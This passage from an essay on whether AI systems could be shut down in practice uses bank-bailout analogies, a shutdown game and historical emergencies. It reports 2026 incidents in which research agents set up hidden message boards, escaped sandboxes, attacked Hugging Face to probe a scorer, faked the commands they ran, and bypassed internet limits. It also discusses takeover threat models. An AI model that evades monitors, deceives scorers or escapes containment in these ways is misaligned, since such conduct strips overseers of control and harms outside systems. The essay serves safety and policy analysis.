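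OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also rejected government guarantees for its data centres and said that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. But OpenAI had asked the government to extend manufacturing incentives to AI data centres (Tom's Hardware, *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk*, 2025). Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that a backstop was not being considered (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren still asked the White House on 18 November whether it planned to use public money to prop up AI companies, and warned that firms might take on debt, make risky bets and then demand a rescue (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI*, 2025).

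*Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) argues that banks and technology companies are not comparable, because failure is normal in Silicon Valley. Sacks's point that other developers would replace a failed one supports this argument if only one fails. It is weaker if several fail together, for example because they all borrowed against the same forecast of demand. Acharya and Yorulmazer describe this problem among banks, where none is healthy enough to replace the others. It is also easy to promise no bailouts before anyone needs one.

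A government guarantee of a company's debts could nonetheless make its models harder to stop. If a shutdown bankrupted the developer, the government would have to repay its lenders. In the shutdown game, while dependence is low, a shutdown is worth 3 to the government and tolerating a breach is worth 2. If the guarantee reduced the value of a shutdown by more than 1, the government would prefer to tolerate a breach, and its threat would not be credible even before people depended on the system.

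Public money could also make a shutdown easier. If the government compensated a developer's lenders and staff after ordering a shutdown, fewer people would have a reason to fight the order. But a developer that expected generous compensation would have less reason to avoid being shut down, which is the problem Kornai described.

### Where banks and AI systems differ

A failing bank's depositors want cash, which a central bank can create overnight. If the triage model stops, the hospitals need trained nurses. Emergency loans would help hospitals hire staff, but only as fast as they could find and train people. A government could therefore reduce the collateral damage of a bank closure within a weekend, but not that of an AI shutdown.

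A bank's insolvency is also easier to establish than a model's misalignment. Accountants can add up what a bank owns and owes, and they broadly agree on the method. Even so, assessments of banks can be badly wrong. In 1981 an analyst called Continental one of the finest banks of its kind, and experts still argue about Lehman's collateral. Misalignment has no agreed measure, so a developer can dispute a finding of it much more easily than a bank can dispute a finding of insolvency.

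Rescuing a bank can also fix what caused it to fail. The FDIC took Continental's bad loans, replaced its managers and let the bank carry on. Leaving a misaligned model in service would keep the hospitals that rely on it running, but replacing the AI company's managers would not change what the model does. The company's engineers would have to retrain it, and they might not be able to tell whether they had succeeded.

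Regulators have had much more practice with banks. More than 1,600 American banks closed or received FDIC assistance between 1980 and 1994, according to Federal Reserve History, so officials could learn from many small cases before handling a large one.

Finally, a bank run forces regulators to close or rescue the bank within days, however little they know. But a misaligned model could serve patients well for years while people became more dependent on it, and the regulator could put off deciding whether to shut it down month after month.

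## What did AI developers and governments do when they had reason to stop?

AI developers and governments have several times had reason to stop an AI system or the work on one, though nothing like a bank run has forced them to decide quickly. Nearly all of these decisions were made in 2026, most of them by developers.

### OpenAI's board, November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company and owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors, so it had the formal power to restrain a reckless developer. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to take those jobs unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the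 four directors who had dismissed him left.

On one reading, pressure had made the board's power unusable. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale at risk. The directors could remove him but could not make anyone work for his successor. If they had held out, employees would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's models. The dismissal would then have caused a lot of damage without restraining that work much.

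A reader of Newman's essay offered another reading, that the board never gave a convincing reason. It published no example of what Altman had concealed. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said the following year that he had withheld information and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. But the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted because of a breakdown of trust rather than concern about the safety of OpenAI's products.

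The two readings are compatible, since people with a lot to lose will demand better evidence. Because the board offered so little evidence, we can't tell from this case whether staff would have accepted a costly decision backed by proof of danger. No one tried to stop an AI system either, and ChatGPT ran normally throughout.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the world could end up less safe. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause unless it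 had a significant lead over its competitors.

The argument has some force, for the same reason that a government is reluctant to stop its own developers while a rival country carries on. But every developer can make it, and if they all do, nobody stops. A developer with a lead also loses little by pausing, so the new policy keeps the promise mainly for cases in which it is easy to honour. Anthropic could change its promise without anyone's agreement, whereas Schelling's house buyer could cancel the bet that committed him only if the other party agreed.

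### The attack on Hugging Face

In spring 2026 OpenAI was training research models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, mostly without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in Artifactory, a store of software packages that the sandboxes could reach. Agents began using the store as a message board, and on 26 May one of them reached the internet through it. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the next incident did not know about the message board.

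That incident came on 4 July, when the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. The security team closed the holes it had found and rebuilt the store, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. They broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and spread through them over the next two days. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, after a security alert. Hugging Face had made the intrusion public three days earlier.

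Stopping the tests in May would have done almost no harm to people outside OpenAI. But the people with authority to stop them did not know they had a reason to, so nobody stopped them for about seven weeks after the first warning. OpenAI already monitored its models' reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It says that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

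Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it quarantined the weights of the research model that had driven the attack. It also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and then decided case by case which work could resume.

### How people read the attack

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining transcripts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already found a general way to produce the answers to their test, which asked them to exploit software flaws. They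 attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway.

In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The tests were small, and the deception was aimed at the scorer rather than people. But people rely on the same transcripts to find out what agents have done.

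OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and blamed several fixable causes. Training had rewarded some cheating, many of the test's tasks seemed impossible, and the tests ran without the safeguards that protect customers. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This is good evidence that customers faced much less risk than the test suggested, though OpenAI was evaluating its own product. Even a hundredfold fall may leave many attacks. If agents attacked in 2% of tasks without the safeguards, they would still attack in 200 of every million tasks with them.

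Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, was far more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), writing for herself, judged that the incident was more than halfway from the simple cheating researchers had documented six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months agents will be capable of hiding a lasting, unauthorised operation inside an AI company. They could then draw in newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. A commenter on her post suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks and hid information because it helped. That may well be right, but her argument still holds, because a company would have trouble detecting and removing such an operation whatever its motive.

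The investigators looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July, so they did not study the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, though they say they disclosed any important redactions. A critic in LessWrong's discussion of the report wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes, and wanted the law to require it if companies refused. Wijk and colleagues thought the arrangement set an excellent precedent.

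Which kind of stop made sense depends on which reading is correct. If OpenAI is right, it made sense to leave the products running and halt risky research until the safeguards were in place. If Cotra is right to fear that the next group of agents will cover its tracks better, OpenAI may never again have evidence this clear, and waiting for more would be a mistake.

### The August pause

On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have critical cyberattack capabilities. It paused some work on the model and voluntarily told the White House that the release would be late. The evidence was preliminary, and Astra had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

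On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a wider slowdown. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for customers. Its largest planned training run and many Astra workloads were still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller runs and work on customer-facing products continued. OpenAI said the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers.

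The delay was short. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the company released Astra on 3 September, first to selected organisations, and limited the most powerful cyber functions to a small group of trusted testers.

Anthropic, by contrast, said on 14 August that its most capable models would not need a pause if people followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so a delay that only one of them accepted could have been expensive. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that Anthropic had also discovered that its models had breached real systems during tests.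 In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, six months after it gave up its promise to pause.

OpenAI had also made a much smaller stop earlier. It said in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, that it had paused its own employees' access to a model built for long tasks, after failures that its earlier tests had missed. In one case the model tried to log in to other computers without a good reason. In another it issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to terminate, but the command timed out. IT Brief New Zealand reported that limited access had resumed several weeks before the post.

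### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the company's internet restrictions. It had to identify the writer of a blog post, and when its search tool returned nothing useful, it found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to question an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run should have stopped automatically but did not, and that staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

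OpenAI had told staff in August to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In this case an automatic trigger failed, so staff had to decide, and they hesitated. If the rule applied, they took at least five times as long as it allowed, even though no customers would have been affected.

The company then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. It also abandoned the model involved, although that model's training had already been penalising this behaviour. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites over the summer. In its own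 report, OpenAI attributes the pause to the 20 September incident.

The pause on tool use apparently did not apply to paying customers, who had been getting access to Astra since early September, although read literally it would have covered them. OpenAI later described what it had resumed as training and "internal inference", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and there is no sign that customers lost service. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that its research settings differ from those customers use, partly because models in development may not have finished their safety training.

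The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI counts it as lasting 11 days, but that count starts from the incident, and OpenAI announced the wider pause only on 25 September. Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to break out of its sandboxes. Some escaped through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. Training now runs without live internet access. But OpenAI itself judged that it was safe to resume. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported several further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, one of which could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) noted that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

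OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still gave it as an example of a model that the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Customers kept GPT-6 Astra, so they missed an upgrade but did not lose a service. The same post says that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review such judgements and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

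By then, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, had proposed requiring developers to justify any frontier reinforcement learning run in structured safety documentation before continuing it. Under that rule, a disputed finding would keep a run stopped. Nothing comparable applies to a model that customers already use.

### What governments did

In June the US government showed that it could stop a released frontier model, when its order led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5. It had also removed Anthropic's models from its own offices, over a contract dispute rather than a safety finding. But in September President Trump refused to slow the whole industry, even though the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown and he had just agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers. He told reporters that the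 United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". He said that people wanted to stop American progress because the country was leading China by a lot.

A government can hold both positions consistently. The June order covered two models from one company and left rival developers free to carry on, so the country lost little of its lead. A general slowdown would put that lead at risk, and because Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown, even a modest sacrifice would seem too much to him.

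OpenAI's pauses, meanwhile, were its own decisions. In August the White House learned of Astra's delay because the company chose to say so.

### Where the stops fell

| What stopped in 2026 | What kept running | How long | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI employees' access to a long-running model | OpenAI's products | Not disclosed | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5, for all customers | Anthropic's older models | 19 days | US government |
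| Training of OpenAI's latest models intended for customers | Smaller training runs and products | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Its released models | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| Training, evaluation and internal tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | Products, apparently | 11 days by OpenAI's count | OpenAI |
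| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Still held back on 18 November | OpenAI |

If collateral cost makes a lever hard to use, we would expect developers and governments to stop mostly training and unreleased models, and seldom services with many customers. The table fits that prediction. The only stop that took a service away from the public was the one a government ordered.

There are counter-examples from other years. Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it had made the model agree with users too readily, even about harmful decisions. The update had reached a vast number of people, but OpenAI began restoring the previous version within days. As with Fable 5, customers had something to go back to. The disruption a stop would cause therefore seems to matter more than whether the model has been released.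 Low disruption was not enough by itself, though, as OpenAI's seven weeks of inaction before the Hugging Face attack show.

The pattern also has an innocent explanation. Most of the known misbehaviour happened in training and testing, where models ran with fewer safeguards, so a developer that cared only about danger would have stopped the same work. Telling the two explanations apart requires a case in which a released model was also implicated, and the July attack comes close. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, took part alongside the unreleased one and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI quarantined the unreleased model and left Sol in service.

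That was probably reasonable, because the unreleased model had led the attack and Sol's customers had safeguards that the test lacked. But the safer decision also protected OpenAI's revenue, so it is impossible to tell whether safety or revenue mattered more. In September, OpenAI similarly restricted its own staff's use of its most capable models while customers apparently kept using Astra.

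## Would people still pay the price once the danger was clear?

The stops of 2026 did customers little harm, so they are weak evidence of what people would do if stopping did great harm and nobody doubted the danger. Many think people would obviously still stop the AI, because hardly anyone would choose a working payment system over staying alive. If they are right, usable leverage lasts until late in an AI takeover, and dependence on AI might delay a shutdown but would not prevent one.

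### What survival is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million value that US agencies routinely place on an American life when they write safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person. For about 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion. The high estimate for a week without frontier models was about $70 billion, or roughly $3.6 trillion for a year at the same rate. A year-long shutdown would therefore be worthwhile if it removed a risk of about 0.1% that everyone would die. If a long shutdown cost five times as much per week, which would be more than half of US output, it would need to remove a risk of about 0.5%.

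*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches similar conclusions by a different route. It finds that, even on the AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low risk estimates, a society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, forever, to be certain of avoiding extinction by AI.

These calculations show what people should pay, which may be very different from what they do pay. The same paper puts current spending on AI safety at close to zero percent of world output. Jones also recalls that early in the pandemic he and two colleagues estimated that Americans would have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid Covid altogether. They gave up about 4%, although that bought only partial protection. People who think leverage will last can reply that spending on AI safety is low because few people are convinced of the danger, and that it would rise once the danger was clear.

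The comparison is also harder when a shutdown would cause deaths as well as financial losses. In earlier work, Jones found that fairly large risks from AI can be worth taking if AI also reduces deaths from other causes. A hospital deciding whether to stop its triage model would have to weigh patients who would die this week against a catastrophe that might kill everyone later. If the catastrophe is likely, it is still far worse than those deaths.

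### Could people stop only part of it?

Shutting down AI might never become so costly if people rarely had to shut down everything at once. The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI) that organisations can use AI heavily and still supervise it. They can give each copy of an agent its own sandbox, with only the files it needs for one task, and delete the copy if its work is bad. Software firms already test updates on 1% of users first and undo faulty changes.

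Lee doubts that competition will force organisations to abandon human review. Banks and hospitals could already work much faster if they reviewed less, but they don't, because the people who sign off on a serious mistake can lose their jobs or face legal action. Even if an AI produced a factory blueprint in five minutes, construction would still take months or years, so a week of review would add little delay. If Lee is right, organisations will keep staff who understand the work, and going back to the old way of working will stay fairly easy.

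*Takeover Not Required* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay that gives its writer's own view, offers the opposite example. Two investment firms use equally good AI systems to trade shares. One has a team study every recommendation, while the other follows its system blindly, trades far more often and makes much more money. Both examples are plausible, because speed matters a lot in share trading and little in building factories. Human supervision could therefore survive in slow, regulated industries and vanish elsewhere.

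A reader of Lee's article objected that a sandbox works only if the AI can't break out of it, and that human approval works only if the AI can't talk people into giving it. OpenAI's agents have since broken out of several sandboxes. Lee says he doesn't really believe in superintelligence, and his argument is much weaker for anyone who does.

Other AI systems could also replace a stopped one, as long as they were good enough and did not share its fault. But the MIRI essay points out that each leading developer hopes to build the single best model. If one succeeded, its model would probably be both the most dangerous and the most widely used.

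### An AI that still needs people

An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working too. A post by AI Impacts, a research group, concludes that "Murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI", meaning transformative AI. People run and repair the power stations that supply data centres. AI chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes skills that engineers learn on the job at a few companies around the world. An AI might be able to work out how to do all this, but it could not be sure without trying. People would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than an AI lying about its goals.

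People could also resist. Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We’re Not Talking About* predicts that if an AI clearly sought to destroy humanity, "millions of people would fight back" by wrecking computers, networks and robots. A capable AI would foresee this and try to win human allies instead. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* describes a similar outcome, mutualism, in which AI and people each supply something the other needs.

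How much leverage this gives people depends on how many of them the AI needs. Suppose that $W$ people are able to do the work that keeps it running and that it needs $N$ of them. Refusing to work stops the AI only if the share who refuse is greater than

$$1 - \frac{N}{W}.$$

If the AI needs 30 million of 60 million people, just over half have to refuse. If automation reduces its needs to 3,000 out of 3 million, more than 99.9% have to refuse, and the AI has to persuade, pay or threaten only one person in a thousand. Rare skills are an exception. If only 4,000 people could keep the chip factories running and the AI needed 3,000 of them, a little over a quarter could stop production.

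Some kinds of refusal would also work slowly. If an AI's chips last five to seven years and are evenly spread in age, a strike at the chip factories would reduce its computing power by about 14% to 20% a year. Cutting off its electricity would stop it at once, but in many places the same power stations and engineers supply hospitals and homes, so a general refusal to keep the grid running would be one of the most damaging ways to shut it down. Refusing to maintain the data centres would do less harm to others, but it would work only if the AI had not found other people to do the maintenance.

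In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Lee disagree about how long this leverage will last. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She thinks AI systems will more likely than not be able to sustain themselves without any people within ten years. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of that within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

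Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra thinks that current humanoid robots are held back more by their software than by their bodies, and that companies will automate chip production because it is so profitable. Lee thinks that robots' hands are much worse than human hands and that robots break down too often. He expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, somebody has to be there to do the last 1%. Lee once wrote that delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere, but six years later they still had not.

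Even if Lee is right, an AI might not need to be self-sufficient to take control. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote in January 2026 that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. Dictators also depend on millions of workers who could bring them down by refusing together. But a worker who refuses alone risks punishment and changes almost nothing, so most keep working.

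In the interview, Lee imagines people wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do, and hopes they would not tolerate it. The Mercatus essay instead predicts that many people would support even a potentially rogue AI as long as others suffered the damage. Human labour therefore protects better against extinction than against loss of control.

### What people did in six emergencies

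People have faced expensive decisions to stop in other fields, sometimes with many lives at stake.

At 9:42 a.m. on 11 September 2001, staff at the Command Center of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learned from the news that a plane had hit the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, on his first day as national operations manager, ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had given such an order before. About 4,500 aircraft soon landed without incident, according to the passage of the official report on 911plus. Commercial flights resumed two days later, and within two weeks Congress approved $5 billion in aid for the airlines and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees.

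The FAA was much slower to ask the military for help that morning. Under the hijacking procedure described in the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17*, controllers told their managers, who told headquarters, which asked the Pentagon for an escort aircraft. The Pentagon then needed approval from the Defense Secretary's office. At 9:49 the Command Center asked headquarters whether to request fighters for United 93, the last hijacked plane. The official who answered didn't know, and said everybody had just left the room. The FAA still hadn't told the military about the plane when it crashed at 10:03. Sliney had less trouble because, as the 9/11 Commission (2004) explained, the law already made the FAA responsible for the safety of civil aviation.

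In April 2010, aviation authorities closed most of northern Europe's airspace because of ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull. The sky looked normal to most people, but the rules required aircraft to avoid ash entirely. Those rules had been shaped partly by a 1982 flight in which a British Airways jumbo jet lost all four engines in ash over Indonesia and recovered in time to land.

The closures began on 15 April. Airlines cancelled about 100,000 flights, put their losses at $1.7 billion, and ran test flights to show that the closures were excessive. On 20 April the British regulator, after consulting engine makers, allowed flights through air with up to 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre, and British airspace reopened that night. Researchers who later analysed the ash thought the original closures had been justified. It is hard to tell how much of the new limit was due to better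 information about engines and how much to the airlines' losses.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, people accepted much of the cost of shutting down voluntarily. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone records to show that visits to American businesses fell by 60% in spring 2020, and that legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of the drop. This is good evidence that people will give up a lot when they fear for their lives, even without an order.

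Governments were slower. The United Kingdom's lockdown began on 23 March 2020, two weeks after Italy's. In November 2025 the country's official inquiry described the government's response as "too little, too late". It cited modelling suggesting that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 first-wave deaths in England, nearly half the total.

The commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know that engineers had advised against it. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it over their engineers' objections. At launch it was 36°F (2°C), and the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven astronauts.

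About half a minute later, a range safety officer destroyed the two boosters, which were still flying out of control. That was the officer's job, and Newman suggested in Second Thoughts that someone in a similar role should have the power to shut down AI. NASA then grounded its shuttles for 32 months, so it did accept the cost of a long stop, but only after the disaster.

On 6 July 1988 an explosion started a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea. Two platforms connected to it by pipeline, Claymore and Tartan, kept pumping oil, which helped feed the fire. Claymore's manager was in charge of his platform and the fire was obvious, but he kept production going for most of an hour while he waited for instructions from the company onshore. The disaster killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that the managers of Claymore and Tartan were poorly prepared for an emergency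 on a platform connected to their own.

In 2004, a year before Hurricane Katrina, officials rehearsed their response to a similar fictional storm, Hurricane Pam. Congressional investigators found that officials were warned 56 hours before Katrina arrived, but that New Orleans did not order a mandatory evacuation until about 19 hours before. The mayor had reportedly worried that the city might be liable if it forced hotels and other businesses to close.

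| Case | Was the danger visible? | Who could order a stop? | Known end date? | Rehearsed? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airspace, 2001 | Yes, after three planes had hit buildings | One agency | No | No | Stopped within minutes |
| European airspace, 2010 | Mostly not | Aviation authorities, following existing rules | No | Procedures existed | Stopped at once, eased within six days |
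| UK Covid lockdown, 2020 | In Italy first, then at home | The government | No | Only for flu, without a lockdown | Stopped late |
| *Challenger*, 1986 | Only to some engineers | NASA's senior managers | Yes, probably a day or so | NASA often postponed launches | Not stopped |
| Piper Alpha, 1988 | Yes | Each platform's manager, who looked to the company | No | Not for a connected platform | Stopped late |
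| New Orleans, 2005 | In the forecast | The mayor, who was unsure of his powers | Yes, a few days | Yes | Evacuated late |

A known end date made little difference in these cases. NASA launched *Challenger* when it could have waited a day or so, and aviation authorities twice closed airspace without knowing when they would reopen it. Rehearsal did not distinguish those who acted from those who did not, either. New Orleans had practised and Sliney had not, though his controllers landed aircraft every day. Visible danger mattered, but it was not enough at Piper Alpha.

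Clear authority explains more of the pattern. In both airspace closures, the people who knew about the danger were sure they could act, either because of their job or because a rule told them to. At NASA, the engineers who knew about the danger had no authority, and the manager at Claymore had authority but looked to someone else to act. The UK government is a partial exception, because it clearly had the power to act and had seen what was happening in Italy.

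These six cases are famous, so they are unlikely to be typical. Only the pandemic involved a stop that lasted for months and affected almost everyone, as a wide AI shutdown might. People often stopped promptly only after somebody had suffered. Sliney gave his order after three planes had hit buildings, and NASA grounded its shuttles after one had exploded. The ash closure is more encouraging because earlier near misses had led to rules that worked before anyone died. The attack on Hugging Face could lead to similar rules for AI if developers and governments agree on what it showed.

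### Why the danger might not become plain in time

A misaligned AI might behave well until people depended on it too much to shut it down, or until it no longer needed people to run its power stations. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that a rational AI would attempt a takeover only if it saw a realistic chance of success. People would benefit from its good behaviour in the meantime, and if it never became self-sufficient, it might never have a reason to change. But if people's leverage faded, the first clear sign of danger could come after they had lost it.

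Some AI systems will be less patient. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though they apparently stood to gain little beyond better test results. Clumsy misbehaviour like this is probably the best reason to expect clear warnings. But once developers have trained the misbehaviour away, people may wrongly conclude that the problem is over.

The danger could also grow so gradually that no single moment seems bad enough to justify a shutdown. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* distinguishes an AI that destroys humanity rapidly from AI systems that slowly accumulate power and resources until they control the future. People are more likely to notice the rapid kind in time to object, if there is time. *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* argues that people who expect humanity to muddle through seem to be picturing only the early part of the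 change, when it is still understandable.

People tolerate very large harms that arrive slowly. The Mercatus essay points out that more than 350,000 people died on American roads in a decade, and nobody seriously proposes banning cars. It therefore predicts that lawmakers will become unable to "kill AI", even though it also predicts that millions would resist an AI bent on extermination.

Success also changes what people count as normal. The MIRI essay describes a hypothetical hospital that saves 100 lives a week without AI and 200 with it. Removing the AI would return the hospital to a level that everyone recently accepted, but people would see it as killing 100 patients a week. By this reasoning, a model that saves more lives each year becomes harder to stop, even if the hospital fully maintains its old procedures.

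Even when the danger is plain, the people who lose out from a stop are often not the people it protects. During the ash closure, airlines lost $1.7 billion and pressed regulators to reopen the skies, while nobody could name the passengers it might have saved. During the pandemic, young people gave up schooling and work mainly to protect older people. Extinction would threaten everyone, so the conflict should be weaker among people who believe in the threat, but those who think it exaggerated would see only the losses.

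Delay can then last until a stop would no longer work. Newman thought a lockdown severe enough to stamp out Covid in early 2020 would have been criticized as excessive. The same problem could arise with an AI system that was copying itself or gaining new permissions every day.

The MIRI essay concludes more generally from such arguments that being able to stop does not guarantee that people will. Hackers could choose not to attack a bank, but no security consultant would advise a bank to rely on that. The essay also describes how the US government briefly considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes in 1931 to honour Thomas Edison, who had just died. Critics warned of lost production and deaths, and President Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights.

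The Edison story is weak evidence, because nobody would have died if the lights had stayed on. Sliney grounded a whole country's aircraft to save lives, with no time to build a consensus. But the essay's main claim is harder to dismiss. It holds that a stop requires a shared belief in the threat, and that no institution is trusted by enough of the political left and right, or by enough rival powers, to create that belief. Americans saw the attacks on television within minutes, whereas experts might argue for years over whether an AI was misaligned. The essay allows that a stop is possible, and MIRI itself is trying to persuade governments to agree on one.

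### Which comes first

Suppose it becomes certain that AI will cause a loss of 10,000 unless it is shut down, and that a shutdown would cause a loss of 60 on the same scale. A shutdown is then worthwhile if it has more than a 0.6% chance of working, so people who expect humanity to accept the smaller loss are plainly right that it should. A shutdown could still fail to happen because the people in charge could not carry it out, or because it would no longer work. If the threatened loss were only 50, perhaps because AI would gradually take over decisions without killing anyone, leaving it running would be better even if that loss were certain.

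The dispute is therefore about whether the evidence becomes clear before the costs of shutting AI down become prohibitive. Lee's slow, supervised adoption would keep those costs low while people learned from mistakes. The MIRI essay predicts that they will rise with each new system while experts continue to disagree about the danger.

Neither fast nor slow AI progress clearly makes a shutdown more likely. A commenter on *The Problem*, a post making the case that superhuman AI would be disastrous, argued that three years of working with near-human AI systems would make it much harder to predict whether a takeover would succeed. Those years would give researchers more time to catch a system misbehaving, but hospitals and payment firms would also come to depend on it more. If progress were much faster, fewer organisations would depend on the system and a shutdown would be less disruptive, but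 officials might have only weeks to recognise the danger and act.

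## Do laws that require a shutdown capability make it usable?

In the emergencies that people handled fastest, whoever saw the danger was sure they had the authority to act. Hardly any official has that certainty about AI. Since 2024, American legislators have proposed requiring developers to keep a working off switch, and some of their bills also name an official who could order a developer to use it. Such laws can create formal leverage, but whether anyone could use it depends on what evidence an order needs, how fast it takes effect, which copies of a model it reaches, and what happens to people who rely on the model.

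A law that only requires a switch can still help, because it makes a shutdown more likely to work. In the earlier example of a system that people rely on heavily, raising the chance of success from 50% to 100% lowers society's action threshold from 40% to 20%. For an official who counts only a quarter of the loss, the threshold falls from 160% to 80%, so an official who would never have ordered a shutdown would now do so on very strong evidence. The law does not reduce the collateral damage or change the official's incentives.

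### How often people have stopped harmful AI

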